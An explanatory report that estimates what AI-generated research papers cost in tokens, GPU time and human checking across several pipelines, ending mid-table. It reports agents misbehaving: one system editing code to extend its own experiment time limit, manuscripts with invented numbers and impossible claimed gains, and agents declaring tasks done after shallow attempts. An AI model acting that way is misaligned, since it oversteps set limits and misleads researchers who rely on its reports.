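# What AI-Generated Research Papers Cost in Dollars and Tokens

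## How an automated system writes a paper and what it is billed for

An end-to-end pipeline is a program that takes a research topic, comes up with ideas, runs experiments and writes a scientific paper. Research groups have built such systems since 2024, mostly for machine learning, where experiments can run entirely on a computer. The groups report costs from under a dollar to more than a thousand dollars per paper. Each system uses one or more large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude. The model usually runs in a loop in which it calls a tool (such as a literature search or a program that executes code), reads the result and decides the next step. A model used this way is called an agent, and the program around it, which sets the stages, tools and prompts, is called its scaffold.

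### From topic to manuscript

The AI Scientist, a pipeline from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities, is a useful example because its builders list the limits they set at each stage. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions. The simpler one starts from a human-written code template that reproduces a small, well-known training run. The model proposes batches of ideas for changing that run. It writes a hypothesis and an experimental plan for each idea, and scores the idea from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility. It then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, for up to ten rounds and drops ideas that look too similar to published work.

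The system plans up to five experiments for each surviving idea. A coding assistant edits the template to carry out each one. If the code crashes, the assistant receives the error message and tries a patch, up to four times per experiment. No experiment may run longer than two hours. The system records results and notes in a journal. The model uses the journal to fill in a blank conference template section by section, then returns to Semantic Scholar for up to 20 rounds to find papers to cite. It gets five attempts to fix errors that stop the document from compiling. Finally, the system's automated reviewer writes five independent reviews of the manuscript, and another model call merges them into a decision to accept or reject.

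The second version needs no template. It writes its own starting code and then searches a tree of variants, running several in parallel, marking those that crash as buggy and extending the promising ones. The search moves from a working prototype through tuning and the main experiments to ablations, which are runs that change or remove one component to see what it contributes. The main experiments and ablations end only when the computing budget runs out, so the operator partly sets the cost of a paper by choosing that budget. A complete run takes from several hours to more than 15. Yamada and colleagues used one model for ideas, another for code, a third for looking at figures and a fourth for reviewing, so a run is billed at several different rates.

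### Tokens and their prices

Providers charge for language models by the token, a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. OpenAI charges separate rates for input, cached input and output tokens. Input is everything the model receives in a call, including instructions, earlier messages, files and tool results. Cached input is text the model processed in an earlier call. Output is everything the model generates, including its reasoning. Output costs the most because the model generates it one token at a time, and cached input costs the least because the provider can reuse earlier computation.

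The list prices below are in dollars per million tokens and cover leading models from three developers as of early December 2026. They come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Google Cloud's price list.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |
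| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |

These prices change quickly. Gemini 4 Argon cost half as much until a promotion ended on November 30, and Claude Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less than the previous version for both input and output. Prices also depend on speed. Anthropic doubles its rates for a faster mode, while OpenAI takes 40% off eligible background requests if the customer can wait up to eight hours. A dollar figure for a paper is therefore hard to interpret without the model and the date.

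### Why agents pay to re-read

A language model keeps no memory from one call to the next, so the scaffold typically sends the whole history again at every turn. Take an agent that works for 50 turns, each of which adds 2,000 tokens of model text and tool results. The run produces 100,000 tokens of new text. But the first call reads 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000 and the fiftieth 100,000, and the total input is

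2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,000 × 1,275 = 2,550,000 tokens.

Those 2.55 million tokens would cost $20.40 at GPT-6.2 Astra's full input price and $1.02 at the cached rate. The actual cost is between the two because text can't come from the cache the first time the model processes it. OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens to write text into a cache that lasts 30 minutes, so the 100,000 new tokens cost $1.00. The 2.45 million re-read tokens cost $0.98 at the cached rate, which brings the total to $1.98.

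If the model wrote a quarter of the new text, its output adds another $1.00, bringing the total to $2.98. Re-reading is then 96% of the input tokens but only a third of the total cost. With a good cache, re-reading makes up most of the cost only in long runs, because it grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, while new text grows in proportion to the number of turns. If the same run lasted 200 turns, the agent would re-read 39.8 million tokens for $15.92, two thirds of a bill of about $24. This excludes the higher rates that apply to very long inputs on some models.

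Research agents can also lose their cache while waiting for experiments. If an agent with 100,000 tokens of history waits two hours, its 30-minute cache expires, and the next call costs about $1.00 to write the history to the cache again. Reading it from the cache would have cost $0.04. OpenAI also sells a 12-hour cache, which costs twice as much to write to.

Measurements on real agents agree with the arithmetic. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 software-repair tasks, with the full history carried into every turn. The agents used more than a thousand times as many tokens as ordinary chat about code. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the one model examined more closely, re-reading cached text was the largest item in every phase of the work, both in tokens and in dollars. Paper writing is a different task from software repair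 but uses the same loop. In two runs of *Beyond the Library* (2026), a project that turned research mathematics into machine-checkable proofs, cache traffic made up about 95% of spending at list price.

The bill is also hard to predict. On average, the most expensive of four runs on the same task cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases total tokens differed by a factor of 30. A price per paper based on a single run may therefore not be typical.

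### The rest of the bill

A complete bill covers model calls, GPU time, failed attempts, human set-up and supervision, and checking. Published figures nearly always include model calls, but some are based on estimated usage. *Prompt-to-Paper* (2026), a bioinformatics pipeline, reports $0.309 per paper, calculated from token counts that its builders estimated by dividing the number of characters by four. For *AIProver* (2026), a system for formalizing mathematics, the builders more carefully recorded usage for each attempt and priced it at list rates. Where they could compare the result with the software's own cost figure, the two agreed within 2%. Even a measured figure can differ from what researchers paid, since many use flat monthly subscriptions. It may also omit small charges such as web searches, an omission that Dupuy, Levy and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the token ledger for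 their mathematics paper, *PCF All the Way Down*.

GPU time is the rental of the graphics processors that run experiments, and its share of the total cost depends on the field. *MatHarness* (2026), a pipeline for computational materials science, has no central record of token use but puts its model calls at no more than the low tens of dollars. Its physical simulations took about 970 GPU-hours, which would cost $1,940 at $2.00 an hour, or about $6,700 at $6.88, Amazon's on-demand price for an H100 processor as quoted in *AIProver*. A figure for model calls alone would therefore leave out nearly all of the cost. In contrast, *AppliedScientist* (2026), which revises existing papers in response to automated reviews, reports about $65 and nine GPU-hours per paper, with most of the money going to model calls.

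The assumed hourly price of GPU time can change the total substantially. *NanoResearch* (2026) puts the template-free AI Scientist at $6.04 per topic, made up of $3.75 for model calls and $2.29 for GPU time at $2.00 an hour. At the Amazon price, the same run would cost between $11 and $12. It also matters whether the roughly $15 a paper often quoted for The AI Scientist includes computing for the experiments.

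The reported cost of a paper can easily leave out failed attempts. Google Cloud doesn't charge for requests that return an error, but it does charge for requests that return broken code. Bai and colleagues compared eight models and found that they generally used more tokens on tasks that all eight failed than on tasks that all eight solved. For Kimi-K2, the difference was about two million tokens. Reported totals usually include retries within a run but may omit abandoned ideas, crashed runs and discarded manuscripts. Yamada and colleagues picked the most promising outputs by hand at each stage before submitting three papers to a workshop. They note that without this filtering, their system would have produced the same papers along with others, at a greater total cost.

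Published figures leave out human time more often than any other expense. Someone has to write the template or the prompts, install the software, and step in when the agent gets stuck. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) does report human time, for a project that ran for about ten weeks and used some 2,400 GPU-hours. During active phases, a researcher spent one to two hours a day on passive oversight, in addition to the recorded interventions. If every weekday had been active, the oversight would total 50 to 100 hours. The paper does not claim that the loop is cheaper than a human researcher.

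After the manuscript is written, a reader has to check that the code does what the text describes, that the numbers match the result files and that the citations are real. Members of the AI Scientist team read many generated papers and checked their code to choose which ones to submit. A price based only on model and GPU charges leaves out this labour, which could easily be the largest cost of a cheap paper.

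### Acceptance and the two costs per paper

Peer reviewers usually judge whether a paper is good, and in machine learning they mostly do this for conferences. Several reviewers read and score each submission. At NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, they rate soundness, presentation and contribution, and the version of the guidelines that Yamada and colleagues gave their automated reviewer includes an overall score from 1 to 10. An area chair, a more senior researcher, then weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. ICLR, another leading conference, accepted 32% of submissions to its main programme in 2025.

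Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference. Each has a theme, and many welcome short papers, early work or negative results. They are easier to get into than the main conference, and the ICLR workshop to which the AI Scientist team submitted accepted 70% of submissions. One of the team's three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as planned. The team judged that none of the three met the standard of the main conference.

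Review is also noisy. In 2021, NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, and according to Yamada and colleagues, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A pass rate based on a handful of papers is therefore noisy too, as is any cost calculated from it.

Cost per manuscript is total spending on a run divided by the number of papers it completed, whatever their quality. Cost per acceptable paper is cost per manuscript divided by the share of manuscripts that meet a stated standard. Suppose a laboratory spends $600 on model calls and GPU time, starts 40 papers and finishes 30. The cost per manuscript is $20, which includes spending on the ten unfinished papers. If three of the 30 would pass review at a workshop, the share is 10% and the cost per acceptable paper is $200. If only one would pass at a main conference, the cost by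 that standard is $600.

The laboratory still has to find the three papers that meet the workshop standard. If a researcher paid $50 an hour spends one hour on each of the 30 manuscripts, checking adds $1,500 and raises the cost per workshop-standard paper from $200 to $700.

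## Cost tables published by the systems' builders

The best-known price for an AI-written paper, less than $15, comes from *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024). That figure is for the system's first release, which starts from a human-written code template. The paper also lists the cost of each run and the number of papers it produced, so readers can check the cost per paper.

### Cost per paper in The AI Scientist's 12 runs

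Lu and colleagues picked three machine-learning topics that need little computing. The first was diffusion models, which learn to generate data (here, simple two-dimensional shapes) by removing noise. The second was small language models trained on text such as Shakespeare's works. The third was grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to generalise long after it has learned its training examples. The team ran the pipeline on each topic with four models, for a total of 12 runs. For each run, they supplied one or two ideas and the model added 50 more.

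| Model | Topic | Ideas | Judged novel | Experiments passed | Papers | Run cost | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Diffusion | 51 | 49 | 38 | 38 | $250 | $6.58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Language | 52 | 50 | 20 | 20 | $250 | $12.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Grokking | 51 | 47 | 25 | 25 | $250 | $10.00 |
| GPT-4o | Diffusion | 51 | 41 | 17 | 16 | $300 | $18.75 |
| GPT-4o | Language | 52 | 44 | 30 | 16 | $300 | $18.75 |
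| GPT-4o | Grokking | 51 | 51 | 22 | 13 | $300 | $23.08 |
| DeepSeek Coder | Diffusion | 51 | 42 | 32 | 31 | $10 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek Coder | Language | 52 | 37 | 23 | 23 | $10 | $0.43 |
| DeepSeek Coder | Grokking | 51 | 46 | 38 | 36 | $10 | $0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Diffusion | 51 | 31 | 21 | 21 | $120 | $5.71 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Language | 52 | 41 | 21 | 21 | $120 | $5.71 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Grokking | 51 | 36 | 30 | 30 | $120 | $4.00 |

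The last column is the run cost divided by the number of papers. The run costs are approximate, and each model has the same run cost for all three topics, so the per-paper costs are not precise to the cent.

Lu and colleagues report that this division gives around $10 to $15 per paper, but only two of the 12 runs fall in that range. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the best papers in the team's judgement, cost between $6.58 and $12.50 per paper. GPT-4o cost more than $15 per paper in every run. Together these two models cost $1,650 for 128 papers, or $12.89 each, which may be where the range comes from. Papers written with DeepSeek Coder, whose weights are downloadable, cost between 28 and 43 cents each. The tables list dollars without token counts, so the runs can't be re-priced at current rates.

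The cost per paper equals the cost per idea divided by the share of ideas that become papers. Claude's three runs cost $4.87 per idea, and 54% of the ideas became papers, for a cost of $9.04 per paper. GPT-4o cost only a fifth more per idea, $5.84, but just 29% of its ideas became papers, so each paper cost $20.00, more than twice as much as with Claude.

The 12 runs started with 616 ideas. The novelty check removed 101, another 198 failed during experiments and 27 failed during the write-up, leaving 290 papers. Each model checked the novelty of its own ideas, so a high pass rate is weak evidence of originality. On grokking, GPT-4o approved all 51 of its ideas, while Llama rejected 15 of its 51. Experiments often failed because the coding assistant couldn't implement the idea. GPT-4o accounted for 24 of the 27 failed write-ups because it struggled with LaTeX, a typesetting language.

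In this count, a paper is complete if it compiles. DeepSeek Coder turned 58% of its ideas into papers, the highest share of the four models, but many of those papers, like Llama's, lacked sections or results. DeepSeek's very low price per paper is therefore partly due to incomplete papers.

The count of compiled papers has also changed since 2024. Yamada and colleagues list the same numbers of ideas and the same run costs, but only 269 compiled papers. That raises the cost per paper slightly for Claude, to between $6.76 and $13.16, and to between 31 and 53 cents for DeepSeek Coder.

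The scores changed more than the prices. In 2024, the pipeline's automated reviewer gave at least one Claude paper a 6, roughly the average for an accepted paper at NeurIPS. The 2026 tables use a newer reviewer, and no paper in them scores above 5. Claude's three runs produced at least one paper of conference standard for $750 by the 2024 scores, but by the 2026 scores none of the 12 runs did, after spending a total of $2,040 on model calls.

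### Adding GPU time

Each run also occupied eight Nvidia H100 GPUs for about 12 hours, or about 96 GPU-hours. Lu and colleagues call the computing cost of the experiments negligible and attribute most of the bill to model calls for coding and writing. Their run totals can't include GPU rental at anything close to market rates, because a whole DeepSeek run cost about $10, which would cover only about 10 cents per GPU-hour even if all of it went to GPUs.

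Ninety-six GPU-hours cost $192 at $2.00 an hour and $660 at Amazon's price of $6.88 an hour. These estimates apply 2026 rates to a 2024 experiment, but they show how large the missing item could be. The next table combines each model's three runs.

| Model | Model calls per paper | With GPUs at $2.00 an hour | With GPUs at $6.88 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $9.04 | $15.98 | $32.91 |
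| GPT-4o | $20.00 | $32.80 | $64.03 |
| DeepSeek Coder | $0.33 | $6.73 | $22.35 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | $5.00 | $13.00 | $32.52 |

Even at the lower rate, GPU time for the 12 runs would have cost $2,304, slightly more than the $2,040 spent on models. For DeepSeek Coder, the GPUs would have cost 19 times as much as the model.

The hardware cost could still reasonably be called "negligible". The experiments were tiny and left much of the hardware idle, and Lu and colleagues think they would have taken about as long on cheaper GPUs. At an assumed 30 cents an hour, the same 96 hours would cost about $29, which is around a tenth of a Claude or GPT-4o bill but nearly three times a DeepSeek bill. A laboratory that already owns the machines would pay only for electricity and upkeep. So the $15 figure is roughly right for very small experiments on cheap or idle hardware, but would be badly wrong for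 experiments that need an H100.

Keeping experiments this small also weakened the papers. Lu and colleagues write that the limited number of experiments per idea often left results short of the rigour of a standard conference paper. The budget didn't cover enough runs to control for model size or training time when comparing a new method with a baseline. This often led to misleading conclusions, since a method might look better only because it added parameters. When an experiment ran over time, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the time limit instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, it saved a copy of the model after every training step, which took up nearly a terabyte of storage.

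Lu and colleagues closely examined one 11-page paper on diffusion models that the system had written using Claude. Its main numbers matched the experimental logs, but it named the wrong type of GPU, cited only nine works and described a result that got 3.3% worse as an improvement. They advise readers to treat the system's papers as hints of promising ideas and to check the code by hand before trusting any result. The $15 figure does not include the cost of that checking.

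### An outside test of the price

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, installed the pipeline and ran it on a topic they chose themselves, how to reduce the energy use of recommender systems (programs that suggest films or products). A third-year computer science student wrote a template that trained a simple algorithm on one small dataset of film ratings. The training ran on ordinary processors, so there were no GPU costs to include.

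Beel and colleagues supplied two ideas and GPT-4o generated ten. Five of the 12 failed because of coding errors, often after the system had tried several flawed versions of the same code. The other seven became manuscripts. GPT-4o cost $42 in total, including automated reviews, or $6 per manuscript. That figure excludes electricity and the use of the researchers' university computing cluster. The researchers also spent about 3.5 hours per manuscript, mostly on the template.

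Beel and colleagues' $6 per paper is far below the $20 that GPT-4o papers cost Lu and colleagues, for two reasons. Beel and colleagues spent $3.50 per idea instead of $5.84, probably because their experiments were simpler. They also got a manuscript from 58% of their ideas instead of 29%, partly because no manuscript failed at the writing stage. They tried only 12 ideas, so the higher success rate could easily be luck.

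The manuscripts were poor. Four of the seven contained wrong or invented numbers, and four had structural faults such as missing figures, repeated material or a placeholder that read "Conclusions Here". The median manuscript cited five works, and only five of the 34 total citations were to works from 2020 or later. The system also classified all 12 ideas as novel, including micro-batching, a well-known way of processing training data in small groups.

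One experiment, on e-fold cross-validation, produced a manuscript that looked finished but was worthless. This recent method saves energy by testing a model on fewer splits of the data than usual. The system planned to try two, three, four and five splits, but its code used two every time. It never re-ran the standard method for comparison, yet it reported that the new method performed better, which is impossible by design. It also didn't cite the existing papers on the method, although they were in the database it searched.

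In another manuscript, the system presented a drop in training time from 116 to 115 seconds as evidence that the algorithm was energy-efficient. Memory use had gone up, and the system didn't test whether the one-second difference was more than noise.

Beel and colleagues expected reputable conferences and journals to reject the manuscripts, and the pipeline's own reviewer rejected all seven. They compare the work to that of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline. If none of the seven is acceptable, the cost per acceptable paper can't be calculated, and the sample is too small to set a tight lower limit on it. At the 95% confidence level, zero successes out of seven rules out only pass rates above about 35%, which means an acceptable paper would cost at least $17 in model calls. The faults Beel and colleagues describe suggest the true figure is much higher.

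### Paying for discarded attempts

The template-free version of The AI Scientist makes more model calls because it tries many variants of each experiment. Its prices come from descriptions of its code repository. *AI Scientist-v2*, an online guide to the software, gives a few dollars for generating ideas, $15 to $20 for a run of experiments with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about $5 for writing the paper with OpenAI's o1. SourcePulse's *AI-Scientist-v2 by SakanaAI*, a summary of the repository, gives the same range for the experiments. One run and one write-up therefore cost about $20 to $25, plus a few dollars for generating ideas.

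This is several times the $3.75 in model calls that *NanoResearch* reports for the same system. A cheaper model or a smaller search could explain the difference. Neither description of the repository gives a separate price for GPU time. Yamada and colleagues limit a run to 15 hours, and renting one GPU for that long at $2.00 an hour would add $30, which is more than the model calls cost.

A price per run also leaves out the cost of discarded runs. By their own count, Yamada and colleagues discarded most of the attempts behind the three papers they submitted to a workshop. The first paper came from eight attempts at the experiment and 24 write-ups, the second from six attempts and seven write-ups, and the third from 16 attempts and six write-ups. They had chosen the three ideas from 161 that they generated.

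At the repository's prices, the 30 attempts would cost $450 to $600 and the 37 write-ups about $185. The total would be $635 to $785, or $212 to $262 for each of the three submitted papers, excluding idea generation and GPU time. One of the three scored above the workshop's threshold, so the cost per paper of workshop standard would be the full $635 to $785. This estimate is rough because the team may have used other models or settings for these runs. It also leaves out the time the researchers spent choosing what to submit.

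The estimate is still more informative than the price of a single run, because a laboratory that wanted another paper of this standard would probably have to pay for a similar number of failed attempts and pay someone to identify them.

### How the bill divides between stages

The figures so far cover whole runs. *Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) also reports costs by stage. Its system starts from a research idea supplied by a person, so it isn't end-to-end. It divides the work among several agents with job titles such as PhD student, postdoc and machine-learning engineer. They search for related papers, agree on a plan, prepare the data, run the experiments, interpret the results and write a report.

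The team measured the cost with three OpenAI models, of which GPT-4o was the cheapest. The other two, o1-mini and o1-preview, were early reasoning models, which generate a long chain of intermediate text before answering.

| Stage | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature review | $0.12 | $0.16 | $0.31 |
| Planning | $0.03 | $0.22 | $0.04 |
| Data preparation | $0.09 | $3.03 | $0.30 |
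| Experiments | $0.18 | $1.05 | $2.59 |
| Interpretation | $0.16 | $0.40 | $0.21 |
| Report writing | $1.73 | $2.58 | $9.58 |
| Revision | $0.02 | $0.07 | $0.09 |
| Whole workflow | $2.33 | $7.51 | $13.10 |

Writing the report accounted for about three quarters of the cost with GPT-4o and o1-preview. Schmidgall and colleagues attribute this to the length of the document. The writing module builds the report section by section, then edits it line by line and compiles it to check each change, while an automated reviewer scores the drafts, so a long text has to be processed many times. With GPT-4o, the experiments cost only 18 cents, or 8% of the total. With o1-mini, preparing data cost $3.03, more than writing the report.

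The amounts cover model calls but not GPU rental. The workflow took 19 minutes with GPT-4o, an hour with o1-mini and an hour and 43 minutes with o1-preview. Renting one GPU for that entire time at $2.00 an hour would add between $0.65 and $3.45, so the omission matters less here than for The AI Scientist.

Schmidgall and colleagues also report success rates of 93% to 96% for the entire workflow, but these are averages over its seven stages, and a report needs every stage to succeed. With GPT-4o, the literature review succeeded 60% of the time and the other six stages always succeeded, so about 60% of first attempts would produce a report. Multiplying the stage rates gives 56% for o1-mini and 72% for o1-preview, if failures at different stages are independent.

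Repeating failed stages has little effect on the cost because most failures happen early. If a failed literature review costs as much as a successful one, repeating it until it works adds an average of 8 cents to a GPT-4o report. Repeating failed data preparation is more expensive. It would add about 76 cents for o1-mini, which succeeded at that stage only 80% of the time.

Agent Laboratory reports an 84% saving over earlier systems, based on comparing its $2.33 cost with $15 for The AI Scientist. The two figures aren't directly comparable because The AI Scientist's includes the cost of generating ideas and of pursuing those that fail, while a person gives Agent Laboratory its idea. A fairer comparison is with the $5.84 that The AI Scientist spent per idea with GPT-4o, which reduces the saving to 60%. Even that comparison is imperfect, since many of The AI Scientist's ideas never reached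 the expensive writing stage.

To measure quality, Schmidgall and colleagues had each model write reports on five questions, such as whether language models are sensitive to word order in multiple-choice tests. Ten PhD students then reviewed three reports each.

| Model | Cost | Experiments (out of 5) | Report (out of 5) | Usefulness (out of 5) | Overall, NeurIPS scale (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
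| GPT-4o | $2.33 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| o1-mini | $7.51 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| o1-preview | $13.10 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 4.0 |

Spending more than five times as much raised the overall score by half a point, but with five reports per model, that difference could be chance. All three averages are well below the average for accepted NeurIPS papers, about 5.9, so the table doesn't show what a paper of that standard would cost.

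An automated reviewer gave an average score of 6.1, compared with 3.8 from the students. It also ranked the models in the opposite order, with the cheapest first. Anyone who used its scores to calculate a cost per acceptable paper would conclude that GPT-4o produced conference-level work for a few dollars.

The students rated the research itself poorly, but they rated the usefulness of a tool that could produce such reports at 4.0 or more. This fits the system's purpose, since Schmidgall and colleagues intend the report to help a researcher see what the agents found, scale up the experiment and write a separate paper. With two of the three models, writing this preliminary report accounts for most of the cost.

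The team also tried a mode in which a researcher reviewed the work after each stage and could ask the agents to repeat it. When the agents ran mostly on o1-mini, outside reviewers gave these papers an average score of 4.38, 0.58 higher than the average for papers the system wrote alone. The researcher's time is part of the cost of that improvement, but the dollar figures cover only the models.

### A paper for 31 cents

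*Prompt-to-Paper*, the bioinformatics pipeline, has one of the lowest published prices, at about $0.31 per manuscript. It uses two DeepSeek models. The more capable one plans, judges drafts and looks for gaps in the research, and the faster one writes the sections and the code. The experiments are calculations, such as aligning short genetic sequences and running statistical tests on data already written into the program, and probably need very little computing.

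The low price is harder to explain given how much work the system does. After the first draft, it goes through 60 rounds of revision by default. In each round it scores the manuscript, finds the weakest aspect, and then adds analysis, looks for evidence or rewrites the text. Every tenth round it reads the whole manuscript, designs and runs a further experiment, and writes the paper again. If the case studies used the default number of rounds, a total of 31 cents leaves about half a cent per round, even if everything before the revisions was free. At 50 cents per million tokens, half a cent buys 10,000 tokens. The total is possible only if token prices are very low, prompts are short, or the process stops early, which the software allows when scores no longer improve.

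The figure may also be too low because the builders estimated token use from character counts. Their more capable model is a reasoning model, and an estimate based only on visible text would miss the charge for its reasoning. A billing record from DeepSeek would show whether the figure is too low.

The evidence of quality is also thin. One human reviewer gave the system's five manuscripts an average of 7.0 out of 10. That score can't be compared with Agent Laboratory's 3.8, because the reviewers and the field were different, and the standard probably was too. The builders also report that revision raised the manuscripts by an average of 18 points on their own 100-point scale. A rise was more or less guaranteed, because the system keeps a revision only if its score goes up or, in a tie, if the targeted aspect improves, and more than half of the score comes from the same DeepSeek model that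 guides the revisions.

The builders tried to prevent the invented results that Beel and colleagues found in The AI Scientist's manuscripts. The coding agent gets up to 12 attempts to make the code work. It runs each experiment and saves the numbers to a file, and the system copies them from there into the text. The system also checks that every citation number matches an entry in its collection of papers, and all five manuscripts passed. This check doesn't test whether the cited papers support the sentences that cite them.

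### Published figures compared

The table below gives costs in dollars at the time of each project. All appear to cover only model calls, and none includes human time. The entries for The AI Scientist's 2024 runs and for the rerun by Beel and colleagues include the cost of ideas that failed. The entry for the template-free version is the cost if the first attempt succeeds.

| System | Date | Model | Cost per manuscript | What the cost includes |
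|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, with template | 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $6.58 to $12.50 | Ideas, code, writing and failed ideas; no GPU time |
| The AI Scientist, with template | 2024 | GPT-4o | $18.75 to $23.08 | Same |
| The AI Scientist, with template | 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | $4.00 to $5.71 | Same |
| The AI Scientist, with template | 2024 | DeepSeek Coder | $0.28 to $0.43 | Same |
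| The AI Scientist, rerun by Beel and colleagues | 2025 | GPT-4o | $6.00 | Ideas, code, writing, automated reviews and failed ideas; no electricity or cluster time |
| The AI Scientist, template-free | 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 | $20 to $25, plus a few dollars for ideas | One run of experiments and one write-up; no discarded attempts |
| Agent Laboratory | 2025 | GPT-4o | $2.33 | All stages from a human idea to a report; no GPU time |
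| Agent Laboratory | 2025 | o1-mini | $7.51 | Same |
| Agent Laboratory | 2025 | o1-preview | $13.10 | Same |
| Prompt-to-Paper | 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and DeepSeek Chat | $0.31 | Model calls, estimated from character counts |

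## A public deployment that produced 166 papers

Most of the prices above come from small batches of papers and leave out GPU time. In February 2026, Analemma ran a much larger trial in public. Its pipeline, the Fully Automated Research System (FARS), ran for 417 hours, used 21.6 billion tokens and wrote 166 papers on AI and machine learning. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FARS*, put the total cost at about $186,000, including GPUs. On average, each paper used about 130 million tokens and cost about $1,120, roughly 50 times the price of a single run of the template-free AI Scientist.

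According to GMT8 Press' *Fudan MOSS team core members release a brand new multi-agent system* (2026), the company's founders had worked on MOSS, a language model from Fudan University in Shanghai. They started FARS on February 12 and streamed the run online. FARS worked on many projects at once, so it finished a paper every two and a half hours on average, though a single project could take much longer.

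### Four stages and a shared workspace

Analemma gave FARS nine broad topics, including memory in AI agents, diffusion language models and continual learning (training a model on new data without losing what it already knows). FARS was free to explore beyond them, and 94 of the 166 papers fall outside the nine. Nobody intervened in a project while it was running.

In the first stage, Ideation, a lead agent searches open-access papers and code repositories, looks for gaps and writes a proposal that tests a single hypothesis. Other agents summarise the literature, argue against weak ideas, and accept, reject or return the proposal. The experiment must run entirely on computers, without human annotators, and within a fixed budget. If drafts of the proposal keep failing review, the system moves on with the best one, so a weak idea can still become a paper.

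The Planning stage exists because language models handle long tasks badly. Tang and colleagues write that models tend to rush through everything in one pass, or report that they are done after a shallow attempt. The planning agent therefore breaks the study into small, ordered steps: set up the software, run the baselines, run the main experiments, check whether the results support the hypothesis, and only then do further analysis. If the results don't support the hypothesis, FARS can skip the further analysis and write up a negative result.

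In the Experiment stage, a controlling program gives the plan to an agent one item at a time. A second agent reviews the first agent's approach to each item before any code runs. Afterwards, the program checks that the expected output files exist, because the agent's account of its work may be wrong. Analemma preinstalled the common machine-learning software and wrote a library of reference notes for the agents. The experiments ran on a cluster of 160 Nvidia GPUs.

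In the Writing stage, one agent decides what the results support and links each claim to its source files, and another drafts the paper from that outline. The system then checks citations, figures and numbers against the files. All four stages read from and write to a shared workspace, which holds the proposals, plans, code, logs and results. Analemma published these artifacts along with the papers, so reviewers could later check the text against the code.

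### How the $186,000 divides between GPUs and tokens

Tang and colleagues don't say how much of the total was spent on GPUs and how much on tokens. If Analemma paid for all 160 GPUs for all 417 hours, that comes to 66,720 GPU-hours, or about 400 per paper. The AI Scientist's 12 runs in 2024 used about four GPU-hours per paper.

The rest depends on the hourly GPU price. Tang and colleagues don't name the GPU model, so the estimates below assume H100s. H100 rental prices rose 40% around that time, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Akash Network, a cloud computing marketplace, quotes SemiAnalysis' one-year contract prices as $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. For short-term rental near the end of the run, Alpha One Index's *Cloud GPU Pricing Index* (2026) lists prices from $1.87 to $6.15 an hour, including $2.99 at Lambda.

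| Assumed price per GPU-hour | GPU cost | Left for tokens | GPU share of the bill | Implied price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.70 (contract, October 2025) | $113,000 | $73,000 | 61% | $3.36 |
| $2.00 (rate used earlier) | $133,000 | $53,000 | 72% | $2.43 |
| $2.35 (contract, March 2026) | $157,000 | $29,000 | 84% | $1.35 |
| $2.99 (Lambda, February 2026) | $199,000 | none | over 100% | – |

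At $2.79 an hour the GPUs would use up the whole $186,000, so Analemma can't have paid Lambda's price for the full cluster.

The token count provides a rough check. In the earlier examples of re-reading, tokens cost between $0.59 and $1.16 per million for an agent with a good cache. At those rates, 21.6 billion tokens would cost $13,000 to $25,000, which leaves about $2.40 to $2.60 an hour for the GPUs. That is close to the March contract price, but the match could be a coincidence because the examples use a model that came out months after the run. GPUs probably made up most of the bill, at perhaps $700 to $1,000 of the $1,120 per paper. Their share would be smaller if Analemma paid only for the hours when the GPUs were busy.

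The total should also include projects that never became papers, which makes it more complete than the price of one successful run. Paper numbers go as high as FA0328, so FARS may have started about twice as many projects as it finished, though the numbering could have gaps. Tang and colleagues mention only GPU and token costs, so the total probably excludes the work of building FARS and the time people spent reviewing its papers.

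### What the reviewers thought

Analemma recruited volunteer reviewers through an open call on social media. It selected 88 of the 583 applicants by research area, academic standing and experience. Most of the 88 were PhD students, all had reviewed papers before, and 55 submitted reviews. The list of reviewers includes two Analemma researchers who co-wrote the paper on FARS.

The volunteers chose which papers to review, with a limit of three reviewers per paper. In March and April 2026 they produced 282 valid reviews of 140 papers, and nobody reviewed the other 26. About three quarters of the reviews disclosed help from a language model, mostly for polishing and summarising.

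The review form followed ICLR's, with ratings of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 and an acceptance threshold of 6, but Analemma adapted the standard to FARS's short papers. Reviewers could not mark a paper down for its length or unusual structure, and they had to treat a sound test that disproved its hypothesis as a full contribution. A short paper with one small experiment would therefore have a harder time getting a 6 at ICLR. The review was stricter than usual in another respect, because reviewers had to check each paper's claims against its code, logs and raw results.

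| Overall rating | Reviews | Share of reviews | Share of these that flagged an integrity problem |
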